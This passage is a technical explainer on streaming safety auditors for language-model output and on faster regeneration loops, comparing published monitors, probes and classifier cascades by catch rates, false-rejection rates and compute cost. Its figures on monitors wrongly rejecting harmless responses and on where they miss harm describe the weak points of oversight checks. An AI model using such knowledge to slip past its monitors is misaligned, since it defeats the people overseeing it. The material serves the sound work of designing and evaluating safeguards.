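A chunk can be meaningless on its own. For example, "Yes, that's safe" is good or bad advice depending on the question, so the auditor needs some context.

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit, splits responses into chunks of 200 tokens by default and passes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk along with each new one. If the operator in the running workload held these chunks for audit, the first text would appear after 3.3 seconds. Guardrails AI, an open-source library of checks for language model output, collects about a sentence by default before running a check, though whoever writes the check can change this. SentGuard rereads the whole response so far at each audit. A fixed window like NVIDIA's keeps the cost of each audit steady, but the auditor misses contradictions between a chunk and text 100 tokens before it.

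Seeing the prompt can also help the auditor. Anthropic's older system had one classifier for prompts and another that read only the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which judges the output together with the prompt as the model writes. The share of real traffic refused fell from 0.073% to 0.038%, but auditing took 50% more compute. The new classifier was also larger than the old output classifier, so the added context may not account for all of the improvement.

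The operator also chooses where each chunk ends. SentGuard ends its "sentences" at commas as well as full stops, so they average only ten tokens. Its splitter has no special rule for decimals, abbreviations, web addresses or code, so it would cut "2.5 mg" after the "2". Punctuation is generally a poor guide to where to split code, so an operator whose model writes code also needs a maximum chunk length.

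### How well SentGuard detects harm

Yu and colleagues tested SentGuard and seven other auditors on five sets of responses, revealing each response one chunk at a time. For harmful responses, they recorded how many chunks it took for the auditor to reject the response. For harmless ones, they counted a rejection at any point as a false rejection. The table gives the averages over the five sets.

| Auditor | Harmful responses caught within two chunks | Harmless responses rejected at any point |
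|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, whole-response version | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 73.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, streaming version | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 58.1% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.6% | 9.0% |

One of the five sets, StreamSafe, favored SentGuard because Yu and colleagues built it in the same way as SentGuard's training data. Several of the other models did badly on it, and LlamaGuard3 rejected 59% of the harmless responses. Without StreamSafe, SentGuard and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard reject nearly the same share of harmless responses (8.1% and 8.5%), but SentGuard still catches 91% of harmful responses within two chunks, compared with 78% for Qwen3Guard. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are general models that received only a prompt describing the task.

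A 7.4% false rejection rate would be far too high for most products, but these test sets are much harder than ordinary traffic because some of the harmless responses were written to look like harmful ones. Yu and colleagues also counted "uncertain" as a rejection. An operator who releases uncertain chunks would reject fewer harmless responses but miss more harmful ones.

Training on unfinished text probably explains much of SentGuard's lead. Yu and colleagues cut responses off at various points and labelled a piece safe if it ended before the first harmful sentence. On WildGuardTest, one of the five test sets, a version trained only on complete responses caught 61% of harmful responses within two chunks, and adding partial responses to the training data raised this to 89%. The comparison doesn't include false rejections, so some of the gain may come from the auditor rejecting text more readily.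 Still, it suggests that operators shouldn't expect an auditor built for complete responses to work as well on fragments.

### Auditors that judge every token

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a streaming auditor that classifies each token as safe, controversial or unsafe as soon as the audited model generates it. The auditor is a Qwen3 language model with a small classifier attached to its last layer, so it outputs a label directly instead of generating a verdict as text.

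To train it, they needed to know at which token each harmful response became harmful. They cut the responses at successive tokens and had several models continue each opening. An opening counted as harmful if at least 85% of its continuations were unsafe or controversial and a large language model also judged the opening itself unsafe. The second test was necessary because some models will continue a harmless opening in a harmful way.

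The streaming version has to judge a response before it is complete, but its F1 score on standard tests is only about two points lower than that of the version that reads complete responses. F1 combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of rejections that were correct. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average F1 on English responses falls from 83.9 to 81.1.

Zhao and colleagues also had people mark the first harmful sentence in 813 harmful responses. In 86% of them, the auditor first flagged harm within the marked sentence. It did worse on responses that included the model's reasoning, detecting the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of them. The researchers attribute this to the unstructured style of reasoning text.

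In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) present StreamGuard, an auditor that predicts how harmful the rest of a response is likely to be, instead of judging whether the text so far is harmful. For example, "To get into your neighbour's house unnoticed, first" contains no usable instructions yet, but most continuations would. To produce each training score, they had four models write four continuations each of a partial response, then averaged the continuations' harmfulness scores.

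With 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard missed 4.9% of the same 813 harmful responses, compared with 7.9% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version. On harmless responses that resemble harmful ones, their false rejection rates were almost the same, at 4.5% and 4.6%. Among smaller models, StreamGuard with 3 billion parameters missed fewer harmful responses than Qwen3Guard with 4 billion (4.8% against 6.3%) but rejected more harmless ones (6.0% against 4.9%).

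Kavumba and colleagues also made StreamGuard's forecasts more pessimistic by training it on the worst of the continuations instead of the average. Misses fell to 3.8% and false rejections rose to 6.8%. An auditor that acts on forecasts will inevitably stop some responses that were about to turn into a warning or a refusal.

In 91% of the 813 responses, the first sentence was already harmful. The results are therefore weak evidence about responses that become harmful only at the end, which are the harder case for any rule that releases text early.

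Both auditors are fast enough to keep up. The auditors that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, while the model in the running workload writes a token every 12.5 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues object that token-level auditors run too often and judge fragments. The first objection is weaker than it sounds. A token-level auditor makes one pass through its weights per token, while SentGuard can read ten tokens in one pass but then needs several more passes to write its verdict. Judging fragments is a more serious problem, and the makers of token-level auditors have had to work around it.

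### Errors that chunks hide

An auditor can check some properties only once the response is complete. It can't run unit tests on half a program, or check that a summary is close to 75 words before the summary ends. Nor can it reject an unfinished answer for omitting a necessary warning, because the warning might still come. An operator who wants to check these properties has to hold back the whole response until the audit is done, or accept that a response will sometimes fail the audit after the user has read most of it.

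Other errors become apparent only as the response continues. A travel answer may say at the start that the last train leaves at nine and later recommend a dinner that ends at ten. Each sentence is plausible alone. An auditor that rereads the whole response so far can detect the conflict when the second sentence arrives, but the user already has the first, which may be the wrong one.

Half-finished sentences cause the opposite problem, because they can look harmful when the full sentence is not. For example, "You can double the dose" is dangerous advice unless the sentence continues "only if your doctor has told you to." An auditor that objects after "dose" stops a good answer, and one that lets it pass relies on the model to add the condition. With held chunks, ending each chunk at a full stop avoids most of these cases and delays the text only slightly.

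The way an auditor is trained can make this worse. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier learned to predict from every partial response whether the complete one would be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if two answers share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, the best prediction throughout the opening is a 50% chance of harm. When training their newer classifier, they gave more weight to positions where it confidently predicted harm and almost none to positions where it predicted none. The classifier is then penalized little for treating the opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer.

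### How false rejections accumulate

An auditor that reads a complete response can wrongly reject it once. An auditor that reads 40 chunks has 40 opportunities. If it wrongly rejects a good chunk with probability $q$, independently each time, it stops a good response of $M$ chunks with probability

$$1-(1-q)^M$$

With $q$ at 0.1% and 40 chunks, a good answer has a 3.9% chance of being stopped. In the running workload, where 88.7% of first responses are good, about 35 users in every 1,000 would see a good answer break off partway through. The chance grows with length, reaching 15% for an answer four times as long.

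The workload's auditor rejects 5% of good responses when it reads them whole. If it also rejected 5% of good chunks, it would reject 87% of good responses. To still reject only 5% of good responses, it could reject only 0.13% of good chunks. An operator who moves an existing auditor from whole responses to chunks therefore has to choose a new threshold.

Successive audits of a growing response cover mostly the same text, so their verdicts are not independent. An auditor that accepted the first 200 tokens will probably accept the first 210. The true rate therefore lies between the rate for one audit and the formula's result. The only reliable way to find it is to count the good responses that the auditor rejects at any point, as Yu and colleagues did.

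Google's measurements show that long text can trigger far more false alarms than short text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read the activations a language model computes anyway. The probes looked for harmful requests in prompts, but a long response poses the same problem as a long prompt. One probe, which judged a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 7.8% of ordinary long ones. The long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, so they had many more chances of a stray high score.

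Averaging a probe's scores over all the tokens keeps a few stray high scores from triggering a flag, but it also dilutes the high scores that harmful content produces. One probe that did this wrongly flagged only 0.5% of long prompts but missed 99% of the harmful requests in them. A better design averaged the scores within windows of ten tokens and used the highest average. It wrongly flagged 1.2% and missed 3.0%.

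Some streaming auditors combine evidence from more than one token so that a single odd token can't stop a response. Qwen3Guard stops a response only after two flagged tokens in a row. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, stopping at the first flag would end 33% of good 400-token responses, while requiring two in a row would end about 0.04%. In practice, false flags come in clusters, so the benefit is smaller, but the rule delays a stop by only one token. Cunningham and colleagues average scores over 16 tokens in training and use a moving average in operation.

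### The cost of constant auditing

An auditor that rereads the answer from the beginning after every 10-token chunk reads 10 tokens, then 20, then 30, and so on up to 400. That adds up to 8,200 tokens, excluding the prompt, which is 20.5 times as many as a single audit of the whole answer. If the cost of an audit is proportional to the tokens read, the cost of auditing an answer in the running workload rises from 10% of the cost of generating it to 205%.

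Zhao and colleagues measured this effect by having the whole-response version of Qwen3Guard reread the growing text after every 32 tokens. Its processing time rose much faster than the length of the response. The streaming version's time rose almost in proportion to the length, because it keeps its intermediate results and processes only the new token. Any language model used as an auditor can do the same if the server caches the text it has already processed, and both Anthropic papers rely on this. An operator who sends chunks to an auditor through a commercial API should check what the provider charges for cached text.

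Using fewer chunks also cuts the cost, and a human reader doesn't need 40 of them. People read much more slowly than the model writes, so chunks after the first can be much longer. With the 0.3-second auditor and chunks of 10, 150 and 240 tokens, the first chunk appears after 0.93 seconds. An average reader finishes it at 2.8 seconds, just as the second is ready. The third is ready at 5.8 seconds, when the reader is still near the start of the second.

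This arrangement needs three audits, which read 570 tokens in total, so auditing costs about 14% as much as a generation. At a false rejection rate of 0.1% per audit, the arrangement stops 0.3% of good responses instead of 3.9%, although longer chunks also give the auditor more text in which to find fault. The auditor also has more context for each verdict. The drawback is that people who skim would see ten tokens and then nothing for almost two seconds. Making the first chunk a full sentence would probably suit them better.

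Auditing during generation also saves compute, because the software can stop a bad response early. On the five test sets, SentGuard rejected harmful responses after reading an average of 5% to 27% of their tokens, which saved 64 to 451 tokens per response. Stopping early helps even if the operator shows nothing until the whole response passes. In the running workload, a rejection a quarter of the way through would come after 1.8 seconds instead of 5.8, so the next attempt could start four seconds sooner.

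### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most responses are plainly fine, and an operator can save an expensive auditor for the rest. A cheap first stage reads everything and passes suspicious responses to a second stage, whose verdict decides. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per response, the second $c_2$, and the first escalates a share $e$, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

The first stage can be oversensitive without annoying anyone, because a response it wrongly escalates only goes through a second check. This adds a short wait, which readers will rarely notice after the first sentence. However, the second stage only checks what the first escalates, so neither stage catches a bad response that the first one misses.

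In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. One checked every prompt, and the other checked every response as it streamed. The researchers estimated that this added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, assuming an efficient implementation. On 5,000 real conversations, the share refused rose by 0.38 percentage points. This figure is approximate because it represents only 19 conversations.

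A year later, Cunningham and colleagues tried a two-stage version of their exchange classifier. The first stage used about a third as much compute per response as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The formula gives 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything, with the first stage accounting for 77% of the total, which matches their report. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A factor of 3 came from updating the second-stage classifier, so splitting the work into two stages accounts for a factor of only about 1.8.

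Once the first stage uses most of the compute, the main way to save more is to reduce what that stage uses. For the production version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe on the activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They illustrate the difference with Google's open Gemma models, where a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

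The probe monitors every response as the model writes it and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. On Anthropic's stored test conversations, the mistakes of the probe and an external classifier overlapped less than those of two external classifiers, which makes the combination more accurate than either part alone.

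Cunningham and colleagues list this system's compute overhead as 3.5% of what the older pair of classifiers used. They do not give it as a percentage of the compute used to run Claude, the guarded model. If the older pair added about 23.7% to that compute, as in the 2025 paper, the new system adds about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate, because the older pair in the 2026 comparison used a smaller output classifier and guarded a different model.

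During December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, in which it judged real traffic without acting on its verdicts. It would have refused 0.05% of requests. Some of those were presumably harmful, so the rate of false rejections is lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the two systems looked for different material and the earlier figure came from a small sample. In their own comparison, the older design refused 0.073%, while the exchange classifiers without a probe refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the production system. The probe's main benefit for ordinary users is therefore its low inference cost.

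A refusal rate of 0.05% also shows that the accumulation of false alarms across tokens is manageable. If false alarms were independent and each response had 400 tokens, that rate would correspond to about one false alarm per 800,000 tokens.

In Google's system, the probe of Kramár and colleagues instead accepts prompts with low scores, rejects those with high scores and sends only those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. On its own, the probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.3% for Flash. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security, compared with 14.1% for Flash. Both missed 8.6% of short harmful prompts.

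Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower overall error than either alone when the probe deferred 8% of prompts to Flash. Even a combination that used about a fiftieth of Flash's compute had a slightly lower error than Flash alone, although the error bars overlap. The overall error counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses, so an operator with other priorities would choose other thresholds. These probes check only the prompt, so their accuracy on streamed responses is unknown.

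Few operators can copy these designs exactly. A probe needs the model's internal activations, which are available to the company that runs the model but not to customers who use it through an API. Those customers can still use a small separate classifier as the first stage, at a higher cost.

Both companies also look for rare, narrowly defined material. In the running workload, by contrast, 11.3% of responses are bad, so a first stage that catches nearly all of them has to escalate more than a tenth of the traffic. Suppose the first stage costs almost nothing and flags 98% of bad responses and 10% of good ones. It would escalate 20% of responses, reducing the cost of auditing from 10% of a generation to 2%. The two stages together would catch 93% of bad responses instead of 95%, so with one attempt per prompt, 0.78% of users would get a bad answer instead of 0.57%. False rejections would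 fall from 5% to 0.5% if the two stages' errors were independent, but would stay close to 5% if both stages wrongly flagged the same good responses. These numbers assume that the first stage can detect wrong answers at almost no cost, which is much harder than detecting a dangerous topic.

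## Making regeneration faster or cheaper

An operator can save time by generating several candidates at once, and save compute by stopping weak candidates early, rewriting only the part that failed, or raising the acceptance rate. None of these methods stops the auditor from accepting bad responses, and some increase the number of bad responses that users see.

### Parallel candidates

An operator who allows three attempts can run them one after another or all at once. There is also a staged schedule, in which the model makes one attempt and, if the auditor rejects it, two more at the same time. For the running workload, the schedules compare as follows:

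| Schedule | Compute, in generations | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in sequence | 1.36 | 7.2 s | 17.4 s |
| One, then two at once | 1.43 | 6.7 s | 11.6 s |
| Three at once | 3.30 | 5.8 s | 5.8 s |

Under all three schedules, 7.4% of prompts go unanswered and 1.4% of users get a bad answer, because the candidates are independent draws whether or not they are generated at the same time. This holds only if the operator chooses among accepted candidates at random or in a fixed order. Software that shows whichever accepted candidate finishes first will favour short responses, which may be refusals or thin answers.

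The staged schedule usually saves the most time for the extra compute it uses. On average, it is half a second faster than the sequence and uses 0.07 more generations. Running all three at once saves another 0.9 seconds but uses 1.87 more generations than the staged schedule, which is about 15 times as much compute for each second saved. Most of that compute is wasted because the first attempt usually passes and the other two candidates aren't needed.

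Generating candidates in parallel wastes much less compute on hard prompts than on easy ones. On a hard prompt, making up to three attempts in sequence takes an average of 2.72 attempts and 15.8 seconds, while running three at once takes 5.8 seconds. This cuts the wait by almost two-thirds for 10% more compute. On an easy prompt, running three at once uses 2.8 times the compute and saves only 0.4 seconds. The staged schedule works well because the first rejection raises the chance that the prompt is hard from 10% to 60%, so the parallel candidates go mostly to hard prompts.

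The table assumes that three candidates take no longer than one. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) notes that the number of candidates hardly affects the wait as long as they all fit on the hardware. In its tests, 120 candidates fitted on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Generating 480 took either four GPUs or four rounds on one GPU, which quadrupled the wait. On a quiet server, a few extra candidates use capacity that would otherwise be idle, because the GPU can apply the model weights it fetches in each pass to several responses at once. On a busy server, they slow down everyone else's requests. In either case, a customer who pays per token pays for every candidate.

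A shared prompt cache reduces the cost of reading the prompt. The server stores the intermediate results that the model computes for each prompt token and reuses them for every candidate. Suppose reading a token costs a twentieth as much as writing one, which is within the range Zhan and colleagues measured on a laptop. Reading a 2,000-token prompt then costs as much as writing 100 tokens. Three 400-token candidates cost the equivalent of 1,500 written tokens without the cache and 1,300 with it, a saving of 13%. With a 20,000-token prompt, such as a long contract, the saving is 48%.

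Sequential attempts can also use the cache if the server keeps it long enough. The cache covers only the part of the input that is identical from the first token onwards, so an operator who adds instructions to a later attempt can keep using the cache by putting them after the original prompt. It doesn't store responses, so each attempt still produces new text.

Generating candidates in parallel, like making repeated attempts, doesn't help when the model confidently gives the same false answer every time, as Chang, Cao and Lin point out in *Monitoring Decoding* (2025).

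### Stopping weak candidates early

When several candidates run at once, the operator doesn't have to finish them all. Sun and colleagues developed a method called Speculative Rejection, which replaces best of $N$ and works in rounds:

1. The GPU starts far more candidates than it has memory to finish, sometimes thousands.
2. Each new token takes up memory. When the memory is nearly full, a reward model scores all the partial responses.
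3. The software stops the lowest-scoring share, for example half, which frees memory for the rest.
4. The remaining candidates continue until the memory fills again or they finish. The user gets the finished response with the highest score.

The method relies on partial scores predicting final ones. For one prompt, the researchers generated 1,000 responses with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them after 256 tokens and again at the end. The response with the highest final score had a certain score at 256 tokens, and stopping every response below that score would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without changing which response was returned. Nobody knows that cutoff in advance, so the method stops a fixed share of the responses instead.

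On general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, Speculative Rejection with Llama-3-8B on one GPU reached reward scores that best of $N$ needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach in a similar time. The researchers also had GPT-4-Turbo compare both methods' responses with those from best of 120, correcting for its preference for long answers. Averaged over three models, Speculative Rejection won 70% of its comparisons and best of 3,840 won 63%. For Mistral-7B, however, best of 3,840 won 77% and Speculative Rejection won 73%.

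Efficiency improved less for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only instruction-tuned model of the three, because it writes shorter answers and so goes through fewer rounds. Chat products use instruction-tuned models, so the larger gains from the other two probably overstate what an operator would get.

Early stopping can also save much less in a loop with three candidates than in a search through thousands. Suppose the operator in the running workload starts three candidates, scores them after 100 tokens and finishes only the best one. The model writes 600 tokens, or 1.5 generations, before audits. The staged schedule uses only 1.43 generations, including audits, and lets the auditor judge up to three complete responses instead of one. With so few candidates, early stopping makes sense only if the user can't wait for a second round.

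Rejecting partial responses outright can save far more tokens. If the auditor could stop each response it would reject once a quarter of it was written, an unlimited loop would write only 3.4 responses' worth of tokens for a hard prompt instead of 10.5.

Partial scores make it more likely that a good candidate is stopped early, because developers usually train reward models on complete responses. Sun and colleagues also expect the link between partial and final scores to vary by prompt, so stopping a fixed share of candidates is too harsh for some prompts and too lenient for others. They suggest training the scorer to predict the final score from a partial response. Kavumba and colleagues later trained StreamGuard this way to predict harm.

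### Rewriting only the rejected part

Regenerating a whole response because one sentence is wrong also discards the correct sentences. The operator can instead divide the response into segments, audit each one as the model finishes it, and regenerate only a segment that fails.

Suppose a response has $M$ segments of equal length and each passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole response passes with probability $p^M$, so regenerating it in full until it passes takes an average of $1/p^M$ responses. Regenerating each segment separately until it passes takes an average of $1/p$ attempts per segment, or $1/p$ responses' worth of tokens in total, regardless of $M$.

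For a hard prompt in the running workload, with an acceptance rate of 0.095 and eight segments of 50 tokens, $p$ is 0.745. On average, the ordinary loop then generates 10.5 responses, while the segment loop generates only as many tokens as 1.34 responses. If the model pauses for each verdict and every audit takes 0.3 seconds, the segment loop takes 10.4 seconds on average, compared with 61 for the ordinary loop.

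An operator who audits only complete responses can still get much of this saving if the auditor identifies the first segment that fails. The model keeps everything before that segment and rewrites the rest. Under the same assumptions, this takes 2.5 responses' worth of tokens but only 3.7 audits, compared with 10.7 audits for the segment loop, so it suits an expensive auditor. Both versions require the operator to start the model's response with the accepted text, which some commercial APIs don't allow.

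Where segments end affects the hardware as well as the auditor. CARDS, an earlier method, ends a segment when the model's uncertainty about the next token becomes high. Segments therefore vary in length, and when a server audits many responses together, they all have to wait for the longest segment. *STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) tested fixed-length segments instead. The test generated 64 responses at a time on one GPU, with a reward model as the auditor, and measured speed in accepted tokens per second.

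| Method | Accepted tokens per second | Tokens discarded per rejection |
|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 210 | none |
| CARDS | 120.5 | 45.2 |
| Fixed segments of 15 tokens | 185 | 15 |
| Fixed segments of 30 tokens | 195 | 30 |

Segments in CARDS averaged 18.4 tokens, but each rejection discarded an average of 45.2. Quamar and colleagues attribute the difference to false claims generated with high confidence, because the model then writes a long segment before the method checks it.

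The fixed segments were fast partly because the reward model rejected few of them. With 15-token segments, the output of accepted tokens fell by 12%, so the reward model can't have rejected much more than 12% of the tokens. A hard prompt in the running workload would have a quarter of its segments rejected.

CARDS scored higher than fixed segments in Quamar and colleagues' main comparison, although they conclude that the two match in quality. GPT-4o judged responses from each method against those of the same model without an auditor. CARDS won or tied 64.5% of the time with Llama-7B and 69.8% with Mistral-7B, compared with 60.2% and 64.5% for fixed segments. Fixed segments also tend to end mid-sentence, which makes them harder to judge.

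### When segments depend on each other

The figure of 1.34 responses depends on the assumption that each segment passes or fails independently, but a model writes each sentence to follow from the ones before it. A response that starts with the wrong approach to a problem may contain no further mistakes and still reach a wrong answer.

Suppose that on hard prompts the opening segment alone determines whether the response passes. The opening is sound 9.5% of the time, and every later segment then passes. The cost depends on when the auditor can detect an unsound opening. In the worst case, the auditor detects it only at the final segment, which fails on every attempt until the software starts the response again. The table assumes that the software restarts after four failed attempts at the final segment.

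| What causes failures, and when they show | Responses' worth of tokens |
|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, each visible in its own segment | 1.3 |
| An unsound opening, visible at once | 2.2 |
| An unsound opening, visible only in the final segment | 14.1 |
| Ordinary loop, in every case | 10.5 |

In the worst case, the segment loop costs a third more than the ordinary one, because it keeps trying to repair responses that have no good ending. Without a rule for starting again, it would never finish. An operator should therefore limit both the tries per segment and the complete attempts.

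Dependence between claims can also help the loop, because removing an early false claim prevents later ones that would have followed from it. *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026) calls this spread of errors hallucination snowballing and presents a method, SHARS, to limit it. A detector checks each segment for false or unsupported claims, and SHARS resamples until the detector finds none. The paper reports far fewer false claims in long answers, with as much information as before or more.

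The details here come from Papernotes' third-party summary of *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*. The detector asks the model several questions about each claim, samples several answers and rejects the claim if the answers differ in meaning. On FactScore, a test of factual accuracy in biographies, 52.4% of Qwen3-32B's claims were supported without SHARS and 73.5% with it. The number of supported claims per answer rose from 9.7 to 11.7. The share of questions answered fell from 99.5% to 92.9%, because SHARS gives up after several sentences in a row fail.

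If a sentence mixes true and false claims, SHARS has the model rewrite it using only the claims that passed. In a test where the method discarded the whole sentence instead, the share of questions answered fell from 91.8% to 54.4% and the answers took 1.6 times as long. This suggests that new sentences drawn at the same point often fail together, contrary to the assumption that they fail independently.

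SHARS uses 10 to 50 times as much compute as ordinary generation, according to Papernotes, and the questions about each claim presumably account for most of that. Rewriting segments saves generated tokens, but it reduces total compute only when audits use little of it. The detector also misses false claims that the model repeats every time, because the answers are consistent.

Segment rewriting is harder to combine with streaming, because the software can't rewrite an opening that is already on the screen, even if no good continuation exists. The best protection is to release text only slightly ahead of the reader instead of as soon as it passes. A reader takes 9.4 seconds to read a 50-token segment, which is long enough for the model in the running workload to write the remaining 350 tokens, have them audited, and do both again if they failed. Only the first segment would then be shown before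 the rest of the response was audited.

### How local rejection changes the answers

Whole-response rejection leaves the relative probabilities of the acceptable responses unchanged. If the model writes one acceptable response twice as often as another, the loop delivers it twice as often. Rejecting one segment at a time changes these proportions because it never discards an accepted opening.

Suppose half of a model's responses begin with opening A and half with opening B, and each opening takes up half the response. Continuations are good 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. Both openings always pass the audit. An auditor with the error rates of the running workload accepts 86% of the continuations after A and 14% of those after B.

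| | Whole-response rejection | Segment-by-segment rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that begin with B | 14% | 50% |
| Bad answers | 5% | 16% |
| Responses' worth of tokens per answer | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Whole-response rejection drops most of the responses that begin with B, because they usually fail. The segment loop is less accurate and more expensive here because it keeps B whenever the model writes it, then regenerates the continuation until one passes. This takes seven tries on average and gives the auditor many chances to accept a bad continuation.

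The same distortion occurs when software rejects single tokens, for instance to force a response into a required format. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model that follows this rule token by token can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking it, but then has no sensible way to continue.

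Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the unconstrained model writes response $y$, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability of all the tokens that the rule allows at position $t$. Token-by-token rejection produces an allowed response of $T$ tokens with probability

$$\frac{P(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

whereas whole-response rejection divides $P(y)$ by the same acceptance rate for every response. Local rejection therefore produces too many responses that pass through points where few continuations are allowed. Weighting each response by the product of its $Z_t$ would correct this. But finding $Z_t$ directly means checking every token in the vocabulary at every step, and vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens.

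Adaptive weighted rejection sampling estimates $Z_t$ from a few checks:

1. The software draws a token and checks it against the rule.
2. If the token breaks the rule, the software removes it from the options and draws again.
3. Once it finds an allowed token, it adds that token to the response. It then continues drawing until it finds an allowed token again, but uses these extra draws only for the estimate.

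If $n$ is the number of tokens rejected in both rounds of drawing, and $\psi$ is the total original probability of those rejected in the first round, the estimate is

$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1-\psi}{n+1}$$

For example, suppose the model gives a forbidden token a probability of 0.6 and an allowed one 0.4. Depending on the draws, the estimate is 0.2, 0.5 or 1. None of these equals the true value of 0.4, but their average, weighted by how often each occurs, does, and that is enough for the correction.

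Sequential Monte Carlo uses the estimates to correct what the model writes. It develops several partial responses side by side. After each step, the software multiplies the weight of each partial response by its estimate of $Z_t$. From time to time it drops responses with low weights and copies those with high ones. In the example of the two openings, half the partial responses would start with A and half with B. After the auditor checks the continuations, about 86% of the total weight would be on A, as with whole-response rejection. With only a few partial responses, the match is approximate.

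Lipkin and colleagues tested this with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The table gives accuracy and time per example for four of their five tasks. JSON is a common format for exchanging data between programs.

| Task | No constraint | Local rejection | Ten complete samples, then a check | Corrected, five partial responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53% (0.8 s) | 57% (1.1 s) | 60% (2.8 s) | 61% (5.3 s) |
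| JSON documents | 68% (2.4 s) | 78% (3.8 s) | 85% (6.2 s) | 90% (10.5 s) |
| Planning goals | 3% (1.1 s) | 18% (0.8 s) | 21% (4.6 s) | 53% (2.6 s) |
| Text patterns | 57% (0.1 s) | 99% (0.1 s) | 78% (0.3 s) | 99% (0.4 s) |

The correction helped most with planning goals, where it was more than twice as accurate as drawing ten complete samples and took less time. It didn't help with text patterns or with the fifth task, writing molecules in a chemical notation. For those two tasks, the rule allows a token only if some valid continuation exists, so the model can't reach a complete dead end. An operator who can write such a rule may not need the correction.

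The method suits rules that a program can check quickly. It typically checks two or three tokens per step, so a 400-token answer would need around 1,000 checks. With the running workload's 0.3-second auditor, those would take about five minutes. The software also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which many commercial APIs don't provide in full.

A simpler version of the idea works for whole segments. Many rejections in a row are evidence that the accepted text has few good continuations, so the software can go back to an earlier point or start over. In the example of the two openings, starting over after every rejected continuation would restore the original proportions exactly.

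### Constraining the format

If the auditor rejects most responses for their format, the operator can prevent those failures instead of regenerating. In tests on text patterns, ten complete samples produced at least one match for 78% of the patterns. Local rejection of tokens succeeded for 99% and took about 30% longer than a single unconstrained attempt.

Speed depends on how the software finds the allowed tokens. For text patterns, Lipkin and colleagues compared local rejection with checking the entire vocabulary at every step. Accuracy was about the same, but local rejection took 0.13 seconds per example, while checking the entire vocabulary took 6.9.

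Output in the correct format can still be wrong, so the operator still needs an auditor to check its content. In the database task, the rule guaranteed valid syntax, but accuracy rose only from 53% to 57%, because a valid query can still retrieve the wrong data.

### Training towards accepted responses

Training can raise the acceptance rate for constraints that are harder to enforce token by token. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) asked in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* whether training could replace the loop altogether. Their target is the distribution of responses that the ordinary loop produces when it has no attempt limit, which contains only accepted responses, in the same relative proportions as in the original model.

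Ordinary fine-tuning can't reach this target exactly, because it never reduces any token's probability to zero. Researchers have also proved that if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, then for some original models and easily checked constraints, no model that writes one token at a time with a practical amount of computation can match the target.

The proof uses a model that writes a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and an auditor that accepts only correct solutions. The puzzles belong to a class in which checking a solution is easy but deciding whether one exists is believed to be very hard. The accepted responses contain only solvable puzzles. A model trained to write such responses in the right proportions would have to determine whether a puzzle has a solution before it finished writing the puzzle. The regeneration loop avoids this because the auditor checks each solution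 only after the model has written the whole response.

This is a worst-case result, and training can still come close to the target. GUARD, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, trains the model to imitate accepted responses and then runs the ordinary loop on the trained model. Let $g$ be the target distribution, $q$ that of the trained model, $q'$ that of the responses the loop delivers and $a$ the acceptance rate. They show that

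$$D(g \,\|\, q) = D(g \,\|\, q') + \ln\frac{1}{a}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Both terms on the right are at least zero, so training that reduces the left side lowers the ceiling on both the distortion of the answers and the number of attempts. If $D(g \,\|\, q)$ is 2, for example, the loop needs at most $e^2$, or 7.4, attempts on average.

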